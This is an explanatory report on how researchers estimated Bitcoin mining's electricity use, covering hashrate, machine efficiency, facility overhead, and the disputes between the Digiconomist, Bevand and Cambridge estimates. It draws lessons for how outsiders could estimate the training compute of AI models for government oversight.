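# What disputes over cryptocurrency energy use teach about measuring AI compute for oversight

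## What is being estimated in Bitcoin mining and in AI training?

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank or any other central record-keeper. Its transactions are recorded in a public ledger called the blockchain, and mining is the work of adding entries to that ledger in return for new bitcoin. Mining uses a great deal of electricity, and nobody registers the machines that do it. Researchers have estimated the total electricity use since at least 2014, and their estimates have often conflicted. Governments now want a comparable figure for artificial intelligence (AI), the amount of computing a developer used to train a model. The developer has that figure, but outsiders generally have to estimate it.

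Both estimates come from multiplying a few terms. An outsider can look up some of them but has to make assumptions about the others.

### How mining works and why it uses electricity

Transactions enter the ledger in batches called blocks. To add a block, a miner's machine has to find a number that, combined with the block's data and run through a function called SHA-256, gives a result below a set target. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into an output of fixed length and gives an entirely different output if the input changes even slightly. Nobody can predict which number will work, so the machine tries one after another, and each try is one hash. The first miner to succeed announces the result, which everyone else can check with a single calculation. The winner collects new bitcoin (3.125 per block since April 2024) plus the fees that users attached to their transactions.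 This arrangement is called proof of work, and the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) describes it as a race in which many miners spend electricity and one wins.

Losing guesses use electricity too, and adding machines does not produce more bitcoin for miners as a group. Roughly every two weeks, the Bitcoin software resets the target so that a block appears about every ten minutes, however many machines are competing. If miners double their computing power, each guess becomes half as likely to win. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance points out in its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) that a miner therefore has to keep expanding along with everyone else to maintain the same income. Ethereum, then the blockchain behind the second-largest cryptocurrency, abandoned proof of work in September 2022. Its backers predicted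 a 99.5% cut in energy use, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some outside analyses support the prediction.

### Hashrate, mining chips and fleet efficiency

Hashrate is the number of hashes a machine or the whole network computes per second. A terahash (TH) is a trillion hashes, and an exahash (EH) is a million terahashes.

No one can count the machines on the Bitcoin network, but their total hashrate, the number of guesses they make per second, can be inferred from the blockchain. It shows when each block appeared and the difficulty, which measures how hard it is to find a block. At difficulty 1, the level when Bitcoin launched, finding a block takes about 4.3 billion guesses on average, and that number rises in proportion to the difficulty. The Cambridge Centre, a research institute at the University of Cambridge, put the difficulty at around 110 trillion in its 2025 report,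 which implies about 4.7 × 10²³ guesses per block. At one block every 600 seconds, the network was making roughly 790 exahashes (EH), or 7.9 × 10²⁰ guesses, per second. Cambridge's own figure for the end of 2024 is 796 EH/s.

About 144 blocks appear on a normal day, but chance alone typically moves that count by about 8%. Over a week the typical movement is about 3%. This is one reason the *Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index*, a running estimate that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance started in 2019, uses a seven-day average. The Congressional Research Service gives a range of 840 to 1,600 EH/s for daily hashrates in March 2026, and chance probably accounts for part of that spread.

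The network's electricity use cannot be estimated from hashrate alone, because machines differ enormously in how much electricity they need per hash. Miners first used ordinary computer processors, then began using graphics chips by late 2010, reprogrammable chips in 2011, and, from 2013, application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) that only compute SHA-256 hashes. The Congressional Research Service quotes a comparison in which one Antminer S9, an older mining ASIC, computes 14 TH per second while drawing 1,372 watts, and more than half a million PlayStation 3 consoles draw 40 million watts to reach the same rate.

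Miners express the efficiency of a machine in joules per terahash (J/TH), which is its power in watts divided by its speed in terahashes per second. A lower number is better. The Antminer S9 uses 98 J/TH. The Congressional Research Service's figures for two more recent machines work out to about 21 J/TH for the Antminer S19 XP Hyd and about 26 J/TH for the Whatsminer M50S. Fleet efficiency is the average over all the machines in use, and should be weighted by how much hashing each machine does. In Cambridge's mid-2024 survey of mining firms for its 2025 report, the simple average across firms was 30.6 J/TH, and the average weighted by hashrate was 28.2 J/TH, because larger firms tended to own more efficient machines.

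### Power, energy and facility overhead

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment, measured in gigawatts (GW), and energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A 1 GW load running continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh.

Published figures for Bitcoin often blur the difference between power and energy. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports the network's current power in GW alongside an annual figure in TWh. Its *Methodology* explains that this "annualised" figure assumes the current rate continues unchanged for a year. Actual consumption over a year can differ a good deal from it when the network is growing.

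Mining sites also use electricity for cooling, lighting and other equipment. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.10 means the overhead equals 10% of the computers' electricity use. Cambridge says that most ordinary data centres have a PUE of 1.8 or higher and that mining sites have a much lower one, since electricity makes up so much of a miner's costs. It assumes a PUE of 1.01 for its lowest estimate, 1.10 for its best guess and 1.20 for its highest.

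### The Bitcoin calculation, worked through

These terms combine into one identity:

electricity = hashrate × fleet efficiency × facility overhead × time

The units cancel neatly. Terahashes per second multiplied by joules per terahash gives joules per second, which are watts.

In Cambridge's survey, the 49 participating firms ran 268 EH/s on 30 June 2024, which Cambridge put at 48% of the network. Dividing 268 by 0.48 gives about 558 EH/s for the whole network, close to the 558.7 EH/s that Cambridge used. At 28.2 J/TH, that hashrate needs about 15.8 GW, or about 138 TWh over a year, in line with the survey's headline result of 138.2 TWh.

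Multiplying efficiency by hashrate gives Cambridge's survey total without any overhead, and a note to Cambridge's chart confirms that it used only those two inputs. Had Cambridge applied its own best-guess PUE of 1.10, the total would have been about 152 TWh. The total may still include some cooling, because the questionnaire asked firms for the total power consumption of their "operational mining fleet" without specifying whether fans and pumps counted, and some firms may have included them. Firms also reported 7.3 GW of power capacity for their 268 EH/s, which implies about 27 J/TH rather than the survey average of 28.2. That average covers 45 of the 49 firms, which may explain the difference.

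Cambridge's survey estimate of 138.2 TWh leaves out overhead, which affects how it compares with Cambridge's index. The index models the fleet instead of asking miners about it, and it gave 137.4 TWh for the same date. Cambridge took the close match as grounds for confidence in both methods. But the index assumed more efficient machines, at 25.3 J/TH. Those machines would use about 124 TWh without overhead and about 136 TWh with a PUE of 1.10, so the published 137.4 evidently includes overhead. The two totals nearly match because the overhead added in the index offsets its more efficient machines. When overhead is treated the same way in both, the estimates differ by about 11%. Both also use the same network hashrate, so their agreement does not test that number. An 11% gap is still small for an industry with no register of its machines, but it is much larger than the 0.6% gap between the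 published totals.

The identity can also be used to estimate the average efficiency of mining machines from power and hashrate. According to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026), Cambridge's preliminary estimate for December 2025 is about 190 TWh annualised, or 21.7 GW. The data service Hashrate Index (2025) put the network's average hashrate late that month at 1,070 EH/s. Dividing the power by the hashrate gives about 20 J/TH, or about 18 if the 190 TWh includes 10% overhead. Hashrate had nearly doubled in 18 months while electricity use had risen by only 38%, because miners were running more efficient machines.

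### The AI calculation

The AI models behind today's chatbots are large sets of numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. The developer feeds in data, measures how far off the model's output is, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats this a very large number of times. Inference is using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a given model eventually ends, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model.

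Governments care about the size of the training job because it is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and so for the harm it might cause. Models trained with more computing have tended to be more capable. A developer can also calculate the amount of computing before training starts, when there is no model to test. Several laws therefore attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount. The proxy is loose because better training methods achieve the same ability with less computing.

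Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and it relates to FLOP as gigawatts relate to gigawatt-hours. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one instruction, which some software counts as one FLOP. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, counts it as two because chip makers usually do the same when they state a chip's speed. Anyone who compares Epoch AI's figures with a developer's own count has to check that both used the same rule.

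A chip's peak speed is the most FLOP per second it can do in theory. It depends on the precision of the numbers, because chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022 and became a standard chip for AI training, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Analysts often measure mixed collections of chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, so Nvidia's older A100, which is about a third as fast, counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent. Other properties also affect performance, especially in inference. Jason Li's *Inference Performance Index* (November 2026), listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, therefore compares chips by their memory and their communication with one another as well as by FLOP per second.

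Training runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a typical utilisation of around 30 to 50% for large training runs.

The calculation then resembles the one for Bitcoin. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give it in this form, apart from the order of the terms:

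training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A hypothetical training run on 20,000 H100s for 100 days would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed, 5.2 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and 8.6 × 10²⁵ at 50%. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and the exact dates, but only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, would have a high estimate two-thirds above the low one. Sevilla and colleagues also describe a second method, which counts operations directly from the model's size and the amount of training data. It avoids estimating utilisation but needs details of the model's design.

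On another page titled *Estimation*, Epoch AI calculates the electricity demand of a cluster of AI chips by multiplying each chip's power rating by the number of chips, an allowance for the rest of the system, and PUE. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.82 for the allowance, which mining doesn't need because a mining machine's rating covers the whole machine, while an AI chip's rating covers only the chip. For the invented run, with 700 watts per chip and a PUE of 1.2, peak demand would be about 31 MW, or about 0.2% of Bitcoin's 15.8 GW. Electricity is the only quantity here that the two industries measure in the same unit. The Cambridge Centre explains that hashes cannot be converted directly to FLOP, because hashing consists mostly of logical operations on bits and involves no decimal arithmetic.

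### What an outsider can see

| Term | What an outsider has |
|---|---|
| **Bitcoin electricity** | |
| Hashrate | A good inference from public blockchain data |
| Fleet efficiency | Makers' specifications for each machine, but no record of which machines are running: a model or a survey has to fill the gap |
| Facility overhead | An assumption, 1.01 to 1.20 in Cambridge's model |
| Time | Known |
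| **AI training compute** | |
| Number of chips | Unknown unless the developer or a supplier reveals it |
| Peak speed | Makers' specifications, once the type of chip and the number format are known |
| Utilisation | An assumption, usually 30 to 50% |
| Time | Unknown unless the developer reveals it |

Fleet efficiency is the most uncertain input to estimates of Bitcoin's energy use. Firms in the survey ranged from 18.0 to 71.4 J/TH, while moving from Cambridge's lowest overhead assumption to its highest changes the total by only about 19%. The size of the network would be the hardest input to find out, but it can be worked out from the blockchain.

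An AI training run leaves no such public trace. When a developer publishes the chip type, the number of chips and the length of the run, only utilisation has to be assumed, and Epoch AI takes a value from comparable models of the same period. The evidence for these values is thin. Epoch AI left utilisation trends out of the main analysis in its study of training compute growth because the data were poor and the effect was small. When the developer publishes nothing, outsiders also have to estimate the chips and the duration, and an error in either causes the same percentage error in the total.

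## Why did estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use disagree?

On 15 June 2021, the two best-known trackers of Bitcoin's electricity use differed by about a third. The Cambridge index estimated annualised use at 90.10 TWh, and Digiconomist estimated 121.29 TWh (Gonzalez-Barahona, 2021, *Factors determining maximum energy consumption of Bitcoin miners*). By early March 2024, the Cambridge estimate was the higher one, at 163 TWh compared with Digiconomist's 146 TWh (Physics Today, 2024).

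Neither team could see which machines were running, so each had to infer the fleet's efficiency or use a method that didn't require it. The estimates disagreed partly because nobody had some of the necessary data, partly because some methods conflicted with the available evidence, and partly because the press presented figures side by side that measured different things.

### Estimating electricity from miners' revenue

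Alex de Vries, a Dutch economist who has since estimated AI's electricity use as well, founded the website Digiconomist in 2014. Its Bitcoin index dates from late 2016, according to the author note to *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint*, by de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues. Almost all media estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use before late 2018 relied on that index, according to *Estimating Bitcoin Electricity Use* (2019) by Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the electricity use of computers for more than two decades.

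De Vries estimates electricity use from miners' earnings, without using the hashrate or a list of machines. He assumes that miners spend 60% of their earnings on electricity and pay 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). Between May 2020 and April 2024 each block paid 6.25 new coins, so 144 blocks a day produced 900 coins. At $40,000 a coin, miners earned $36 million a day and would have spent $21.6 million of it on electricity. At 5 cents per kWh, that buys 432 million kWh a day, or about 158 TWh a year. If miners paid 10 cents, the estimate would halve to about 79 TWh. An error in the 60% would change the estimate proportionally.

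The economic argument for this is that competition uses up miners' income. Adding machines earns miners as a group no extra bitcoin, but it wins a larger share for the miner who does it, so somebody will expand as long as there is profit to be made. Gonzalez-Barahona writes the resulting ceiling as follows:

maximum electricity = (miners' revenue − hardware and other costs) ÷ electricity price

In a scenario close to June 2021, miners earn 365,000 coins a year including fees, at €30,000 each, for revenue of €10.95 billion. After spending €5 billion on hardware, they have €5.95 billion left for electricity. That buys 198 TWh at the scenario's price of 3 euro cents per kWh, but would buy only 119 TWh at 5 cents.

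Gonzalez-Barahona's figures also help show when it is reasonable to assume that electricity takes 60% of mining revenue. If competition raises miners' costs until they equal revenue, electricity's share depends on its price relative to the hardware cost per kWh the machine consumes. With electricity at 5 cents per kWh, a 60% share requires other costs of about 3.3 cents per kWh. At June 2021 prices, and with each machine written off over two years, hardware cost about 3.7 euro cents per kWh for the Antminer S9 SE, an older model, and about 13 for the newer S19j Pro. Electricity at 5 euro cents would therefore take roughly 57% of revenue with the S9 SE and 27% with the S19j Pro. If the S19j Pro ran for four years, the share would be about 43%.

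### The argument over the 60% share

The index's most persistent critic was Marc Bevand, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who blogs as mrb. In *Serious faults in Digiconomist's Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index*, a post he first published in early 2017 and kept revising, Bevand wrote that de Vries had at first assumed miners spent all their revenue on electricity, then 65%, then 60%. De Vries had justified the later figures by comparing the Antminer S9's lifetime electricity cost of $745 to $1,159 with its production cost of $500. Bevand objected that most miners pay more than the production cost. The S9 had sold for between $1,058 and $2,320, and at $2,000, electricity's share of the combined cost falls to between 27% and 37%.

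De Vries gave some good answers in the comments under the post. A miner who already owns a machine has already spent the purchase price, so there is no reason to stop while the machine earns more than its electricity costs. Electricity's share of revenue therefore rises as the machine ages. Bevand's own estimates, in the companion post *Electricity consumption of Bitcoin*, show this. Electricity took 15% of an Antminer S5's revenue on its first day in December 2014, 37% thirteen months later and 80% when the reward per block halved in July 2016. Bevand found lifetime shares of only 6.3% to 38.6% across ten machines, but he counted revenue only up to March 2018, and miners kept using the S9, at 12.3%, for years after that.

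De Vries also used revenue to check hardware estimates. Bevand's efficiency estimate from early 2017 implied that miners spent only 20% to 25% of their revenue on electricity, and de Vries doubted that such margins would last for a machine's whole life. He wrote that the index was meant to be economically credible from day to day, not perfect, and that readers should allow for an error of 25% either way.

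Bevand replied that the hashrate was rising fast because newcomers expected to earn back the cost of their machines, and they could not do that if electricity took nearly all the revenue. Another commenter pointed out that the two men were talking about different decisions. The owner of a machine compares its revenue with its electricity bill alone, but an investor deciding whether to buy one also has to consider the cost of the hardware. A fixed 60% could describe a settled market in which few people are buying. But Bitcoin's price rose about 25-fold during 2017, by Koomey's figures, and the market was far from settled.

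Some later evidence favours de Vries's approach. In *Recent Developments in Blockchain Technology and their Impact on Energy Consumption*, Sedlmeir, Buhl and colleagues (2021) compared the hashrate with the price of bitcoin before and after the reward halved in May 2020. The hashrate fell when the price dropped in March, recovered with it, and fell again after the halving. They concluded that a ceiling based on revenue was a fairly good estimate of actual electricity use. However, their comparison shows that mining responds to revenue, not what share of that revenue miners spend on electricity. Their ceiling for early 2020 was about 120 TWh, twice the 60 TWh that the network would have needed if everyone had run the most efficient machines.

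The index also depended on the period over which de Vries averaged the price of bitcoin. He averaged the price before calculating revenue because miners need months to build a site. Bevand found that the period had grown from 60 days in May 2017 to 439 days by March 2018, and that the website no longer stated it. In March 2018 the 60-day average price was $10,300 and the 439-day average was $5,100, so the choice of period alone could halve or double the estimate. De Vries told Bevand that the period depended on how volatile the price had been, and that outsiders could still come close to reproducing the result. Koomey was also dissatisfied with the index, which stayed at exactly 73.12146 TWh from the end of July to mid-November 2018 even though the price varied by more than 40%.

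### Bounding the total with real machines

Bevand's own method starts from the hashrate and works out which machines could have produced it, first by testing which were profitable. On 26 February 2017, miners earned an average of about $0.0000078 per terahash, enough to buy about 560 joules of electricity at 5 cents per kWh. At that price, any machine that used more than 560 J/TH was losing money.

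He then divided the period since December 2014 into ten phases, according to when machines entered and left the market. For the upper bound, he assumed that all the hashrate added in each phase came from the least efficient machine on sale that was still profitable, and that nobody upgraded afterwards. This gave an average of 238 J/TH and, at the network's 3.25 EH/s, a load of 774 MW, or 6.78 TWh a year. For the lower bound, he assumed that everyone had already switched to the best machines, at 100 J/TH, which gave 325 MW, or 2.85 TWh a year. His best guess, 4.12 to 4.73 TWh a year, relied on what he called "educated guesses" about market shares.

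Excluding hardware that would be unprofitable to run narrows an estimate considerably. Karl O'Dwyer and David Malone, who published the first academic estimate in 2014, based their range on the least and most efficient hardware they had reviewed. Koomey objected that they had not considered whether the economics of mining would push the real fleet towards the efficient end. He read their range as 0.01 to 10 GW, a factor of a thousand, while Bevand's upper bound was only 2.4 times his lower one. Bevand lowered his upper bound from 861 MW to 774 MW after Canaan, a manufacturer, told him how many chips it had made for one inefficient model.

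Bevand assumed that every miner paid 5 cents per kWh, although miners with cheaper power could keep less efficient machines running, and he left out site overhead, which he put at about 5%. Even so, his bounds are good enough to reveal a problem with Digiconomist's figure for 11 January 2018. Bevand estimated 14.19 to 27.47 TWh a year for that day, with a best guess of 18.40, while Digiconomist estimated 40.24. At the day's hashrate of 16.2 EH/s, Digiconomist's figure would require an average of about 284 J/TH including overhead, which is nearly three times what an Antminer S9 used and well above Bevand's worst case of 194 J/TH. Digiconomist also counted Bitcoin Cash, a smaller offshoot of Bitcoin that runs on the same machines, but that and the missing overhead are unlikely to explain why its figure was 46% above Bevand's upper bound. The more plausible explanation is its assumption that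 miners spent 60% of their revenue on electricity, because revenue had risen faster than miners could install machines.

### Cambridge's equal mix of machines

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance based its index on Bevand's approach. Every day the index calculates which of more than 100 listed machines would be profitable at 5 cents per kWh. The lowest estimate assumes that everyone runs the most efficient machine, and the highest assumes that everyone runs the least efficient one that is still profitable. For the best guess, the original index took a plain average of all the profitable machines.

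This average gives each model the same weight, however many units it sold, and Cambridge acknowledged from early on that sales had not been equal. The error also grows in a boom. Suppose that five models are profitable to run, using 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 J/TH, for an average of 50. If the price of bitcoin then rises enough to make two old models profitable again, at 100 and 120 J/TH, the average rises to 67 and the estimate rises by a third, even if every one of those old machines has been scrapped. In reality, miners buy the newest machines during a boom. Cambridge later found that the method had overweighted old hardware, especially in 2021, and revised the index in August 2023, as Neumueller (2023) announced in *Bitcoin electricity consumption*.

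### Tracing the gaps between the indexes

| Date | Estimate from hardware, TWh a year | Digiconomist, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2018 | Bevand: 18.40 (range 14.19 to 27.47) | 40.24 |
| 15 June 2021 | Cambridge: 90.10 (range 33.66 to 226.24) | 121.29 (minimum 42.22) |
| Early March 2024 | Cambridge: 163 | 146 |

The two estimates for June 2021 imply different levels of machine efficiency. Gonzalez-Barahona quotes a network hashrate of about 136 EH/s for 13 June. At that rate, Cambridge's 90.10 TWh implies about 75 joules per terahash (J/TH) including overhead, and Digiconomist's 121.29 TWh implies about 102. The best machines then on sale used about 30. Digiconomist's figure therefore implies that the average machine was about as efficient as an Antminer S9 from 2016. Cambridge's figure was probably too high, given what Cambridge later concluded about 2021, so Digiconomist's was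 probably further off.

Still, 121.29 TWh is well inside Cambridge's range of about 34 to 226 TWh. The range is wide because nobody knew how many machines of each model were running, and any total within it was compatible with the hashrate and the profitability test. Two best guesses that differ by a third do not contradict each other when the range is that wide, although newspapers usually printed only the best guess.

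The price of electricity was another unknown. De Vries and Cambridge both assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the price doesn't explain the gap between their estimates, but both totals depend on it. In Cambridge's model, a higher price makes old machines unprofitable, and the model then excludes them. Using data from July 2022, *Promoting Rigour in Blockchain's Energy & Environmental Footprint Research* (Sai and Vranken, 2022) found that raising the price to 10 cents cut Cambridge's estimate by about 38%.

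Averaging the price of bitcoin also affected Digiconomist's figure in 2021. If de Vries still assumed that miners spent 60% of their revenue on electricity at 5 cents per kWh, 121.29 TWh corresponds to an average price of about $31,000 a coin before fees, when a coin was trading at roughly $36,000. The average was slow to react to change. In mid-2021, while China was closing its mines, Bitcoin Magazine, which promotes Bitcoin, complained that Digiconomist's figure had risen by 34% while the hashrate had fallen by 55% and mining revenue by 73%. A long average can keep rising after the price drops, as long as the prices entering it are higher than the year-old prices leaving it.

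The same assumption helps to explain the reversal in 2024. Bitcoin was trading at around $73,000 when Physics Today went to press that spring. If miners had spent 60% of their income at that price on electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would have used about 288 TWh a year, far above Cambridge's 163. The published 146 TWh corresponds to about $37,000 a coin, because Digiconomist's estimate followed miners' past income. It had dropped by more than two-thirds between mid-2022 and January 2023 as the price collapsed, and had been climbing back since. Cambridge's estimate overtook it because Cambridge's model followed the hashrate, which was about four times as high in mid-2024 as in June 2021, while the price had only doubled. Whether Digiconomist came out above or below Cambridge in a given month depended largely on how far back de Vries averaged the price.

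### Forecasts and averages based on transactions

In October 2018 Camilo Mora and colleagues argued in *Nature Climate Change* that emissions from Bitcoin alone could push global warming above 2°C. They assumed that people would adopt Bitcoin as they had other new technologies, and that emissions would grow in proportion to the number of transactions. Under these assumptions, warming could pass 2°C within about three decades, and as early as 2033 in the fastest case.

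The journal later published several replies, including one that Koomey co-wrote. Sai and Vranken, who reviewed the dispute, describe several errors. Mora and colleagues picked mining machines from a list at random, so their calculation treated old models that could no longer cover their electricity cost as just as likely to mine a block as new ones. They assumed the machines' efficiency would stay constant for the next hundred years. They also located miners by the internet addresses of mining pools, which are groups whose members share their income and can live anywhere. Koomey worked out the electricity use implied by the article's emissions estimate for 2017 and found it was 5 to 40 times the credible estimates.

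Missing data cannot explain errors of that size. The hashrate, the machines' specifications and the price of bitcoin were all public, as was the profitability test that Bevand and others had used since early 2017. Any of these would have shown that the starting point for 2017 was too high.

The assumption about transactions was wrong for a more basic reason. As Sedlmeir and colleagues explain, a block takes the same amount of mining whether it holds one transaction or thousands. Bitcoin's software caps the size of a block, and the network handles only a few transactions per second. If the cap were raised and the number of transactions doubled, the amount of mining would not have to change. Transactions do affect electricity use indirectly, because the fees users pay are part of miners' revenue. Gonzalez-Barahona puts fees at roughly 50 to 100 coins a day in June 2021, compared with 900 new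 coins a day, so the effect was small then. The effect will grow as the reward for each block continues to halve.

This is also why figures for electricity per transaction are easy to misread. At four transactions a second, Cambridge's June 2021 estimate of 90.10 TWh a year comes to about 710 kWh per transaction, several weeks of electricity for an average German household. That average is correct, and it is a fair way to show that the network uses a lot of electricity for the number of payments it handles. But one more payment adds almost no electricity use, so the average cannot predict how consumption would change if more people paid with bitcoin. Sedlmeir and colleagues call Bitcoin's consumption disproportionate to its performance, but warn against using the average to make such predictions.

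### Dates and definitions

Other figures disagreed only because they referred to different days. Between 26 February 2017 and 11 January 2018, Bevand's estimate and Digiconomist's both grew about fourfold. Two figures given for "2017" could therefore differ by a factor of four even if neither method was wrong. Annualised figures add to the confusion because they project the rate on one day over a whole year. The network used much less than the annualised 18.40 TWh in the twelve months before 11 January 2018. Of the 128 studies that Sai and Vranken examined, 32% did not give the date of their data or analysis.

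Comparisons with countries often confused electricity with energy. Countries use petrol, heating gas and other fuels as well as electricity, but a mine uses almost only electricity. According to *Bitcoin's Carbon Footprint Revisited* (2023), Bitcoin would have ranked 28th among 70 countries by electricity consumption in 2019, and 63rd by energy consumption. The same paper quotes estimates from the investment firm CoinShares that Bitcoin used 0.50% of the world's electricity and 0.14% of its energy. Bevand complained to de Vries in December 2016 that Digiconomist used the word "energy" when comparing electricity use.

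### Koomey's rules

In a 2019 report, Koomey tried to sort the good estimates from the bad. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group in Washington, paid for it. Koomey says that dozens of people had asked for such a report and that Coin Center was the first to offer money. The outside reviewers included staff of the mining company Bitfury, along with Bevand and Harald Vranken, who had each produced one of the three estimates that Koomey judged credible. The third was by Max Krause and Thabet Tolaymat. De Vries was not among the reviewers Koomey thanked. The funding is a reason to check Koomey's criticisms, and the main ones can be checked because anyone could see that Digiconomist's line was flat for months, and Bevand had published his data.

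Koomey condensed the advice into seven rules in a blog post, *My new report* (2019):

1. Give the exact day to which an estimate applies.
2. Document the data and method fully enough for a competent researcher to reproduce the result.
3. Do not fill gaps in the data with guesses. Collect the data, or else publish nothing or say plainly how weak the result is.
4. Measure electricity use in the field, for single machines and for whole sites, and build the total up from those measurements.
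5. Allow for location. In the United States in 2018, industrial electricity cost five times as much in the most expensive state as in the cheapest.
6. State all the uncertainties, in words where there are no numbers.
7. Do not extrapolate into the future. The full report allows projections of a few years at most.

The last rule was aimed at Mora and colleagues, and at headlines like *Newsweek*'s in December 2017 that Bitcoin was on course to use all the world's energy by 2020. Koomey had seen similar claims around 2000, when widely quoted studies claimed that computers and the internet used 13% of US electricity and would use half of it within ten years. Koomey and others measured the share at 3%, but it took years of research to correct the record.

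Nobody could follow the fourth rule in 2019. Koomey wrote that every estimate in the review, including the three credible ones, relied to some extent on assumptions about the efficiency of mining machines, because nobody had measured the fleet. None of the estimates appeared to include the overhead of mining sites, which might have added 5% to 20%. The credible estimates differed from the rest because readers could see their assumptions, which were consistent with what was known about real machines. All three worked from the hashrate and lists of mining hardware, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

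### Poor documentation and borrowed assumptions

Sai and Vranken's review, which covered academic papers, blog posts and industry reports, found that most of the field fell short of the second rule. Of the 128 studies, 34% did not describe their design well enough for others to repeat the work, and 43% did not share their data. Two-thirds did not share their code, according to the review's table, though its text gives the figure as 79%. The review also found that 79% used outside data without discussing whether the data were reliable. Vranken had his own estimate in this debate, and the review strongly criticises Digiconomist, but it also criticises Cambridge. Cambridge published a log of its changes without giving the parameter values behind each version, and a new version could alter the figures for past years. Digiconomist had no such log.

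Studies also borrowed assumptions from one another. In a 2018 article, de Vries assumed that a mining machine stays profitable for one to two years. Sai and Vranken found that many later studies adopted this figure, although miners were still using the Antminer S9 at the end of 2021, more than five years after its release. An electricity price of 5 cents per kWh spread in the same way. Most studies after 2019 used it because Cambridge did, and Cambridge had based it on conversations with miners that it didn't document publicly. A reader who saw the same price in dozens of papers might have thought it was well established.

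Corrections spread more slowly. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans*, a paper from November 2024, still calculated Bitcoin's consumption from an equal mix of profitable machines, more than a year after Cambridge had abandoned that method as biased towards old hardware. The paper estimated 148.12 TWh a year and used that figure for the rest of its analysis.

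## Which disclosures narrowed the disagreement about Bitcoin?

Researchers could work out Bitcoin's hashrate from the start, but they lacked reliable information about the mining machines. Some appeared from 2018, first in hardware makers' documents for investors, and later in customs records, patterns that machines leave in the blockchain, and surveys of mining firms. Each source helped pin down the machines' overall efficiency, and the estimates moved closer together, although none of the sources measures the network's electricity use.

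### Hardware makers' filings

In 2018 the three largest makers of Bitcoin mining machines, Bitmain, Canaan and Ebang, applied to sell shares to the public. The documents they had to provide describing their businesses to investors included estimates of each maker's market share. Saxo Bank's *Forget ICOs crypto miners are looking to IPO* (2018) gives Bitmain 60% to 65% of the computing power shipped, Canaan 17% to 20% and Ebang 6% to 11%. The figures are ranges because Canaan's and Ebang's documents gave different estimates.

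*The Carbon Footprint of Bitcoin* (Stoll, Klaaßen and Gallersdörfer, 2019) estimated electricity use from these filings and from information about mining sites and mining pools. Bevand had made educated guesses about market shares, and the first Cambridge index gave every profitable model the same share.

Even rough market shares make an estimate of average efficiency much more accurate. Suppose one maker's machines average 100 J/TH, another's 130 and a third's 150. The plain average is 127. If the makers supplied 65%, 20% and 15% of the hashrate, the true average is 114. Shares of 60%, 20% and 20% from another filing would give 116, which is still much closer to the true average than 127 is.

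The first Cambridge index nevertheless came close to Stoll and colleagues' figure, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's methodology. The weights made little difference in those years because new machines were so much better that old ones soon failed the profitability test, leaving few models to weight. The agreement therefore did not show how the index would behave in 2021, when high prices made many old models profitable again.

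Bitmain, the largest maker, let its 2018 application lapse the following year and so never began publishing regular accounts. In Cambridge's 2024 survey, Bitmain had made 82.0% of respondents' machines, weighted by hashrate. MicroBT, which was not one of the three 2018 applicants, had made 15.0%, and Canaan 2.1%.

### Checking the Cambridge index against Canaan's sales

Canaan listed its shares in the United States, and its annual reports give the computing power it sold in each product series. When Cambridge reviewed its index in 2023, Neumueller added up Canaan's sales from 2017 to 2021 and sorted them by the year each series came out. He then compared the result with the machines the index assumed were running at the end of 2021.

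| Age of machine | Canaan's sales | Old index | Revised index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 44.8% | 12.1% | 20.9% |
| 1 to 2 years | 12.4% | 20.3% | 27.6% |
| 2 to 3 years | 19.7% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| 3 to 4 years | 17.8% | 27.0% | 18.6% |
| 4 to 5 years | About 5% | 13.5% | About 5% |

The old index assigned about 40% of the hashrate to machines at least three years old, whereas Canaan's sales suggested about 23%. The revised index matches Canaan's figure for those older machines, but it moved only about a quarter of the way towards Canaan's figure for the newest ones.

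Evidence from 2021 also pointed to a newer fleet. After China banned mining that year, so many miners were looking for space in data centres that some new machines sat in warehouses. Neumueller reasoned that a miner with too little space would be unlikely to fill it with old machines.

Cambridge still had reasons not to rely entirely on Canaan's figures. Canaan sold only about 17% to 18% of all mining machines, by the estimates Neumueller used, and its 2020 series sold poorly, while Bitmain's S19 series from the same period appears to have sold well. Some of the machines Canaan sold in 2021 were also probably still in transit or storage at the end of the year, so the 44.8% is likely too high. But Neumueller assumed that every machine sold since 2017 was still running, which overstates the share of old ones.

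Canaan's 2.1% in the 2024 survey is far below 17%. Although the survey leaned towards American firms, a gap that large also suggests that Canaan was a weak stand-in for the market.

Canaan's figures showed that the old weights were wrong, but Cambridge instead based the new ones on the accounts of listed mining companies, which often write off their machines in equal yearly amounts over five years. In the revised index, a machine model has full weight in its first year, and its weight then falls by 0.2 a year until it reaches zero. The first year starts two months after the model's release, to allow for delivery and installation.

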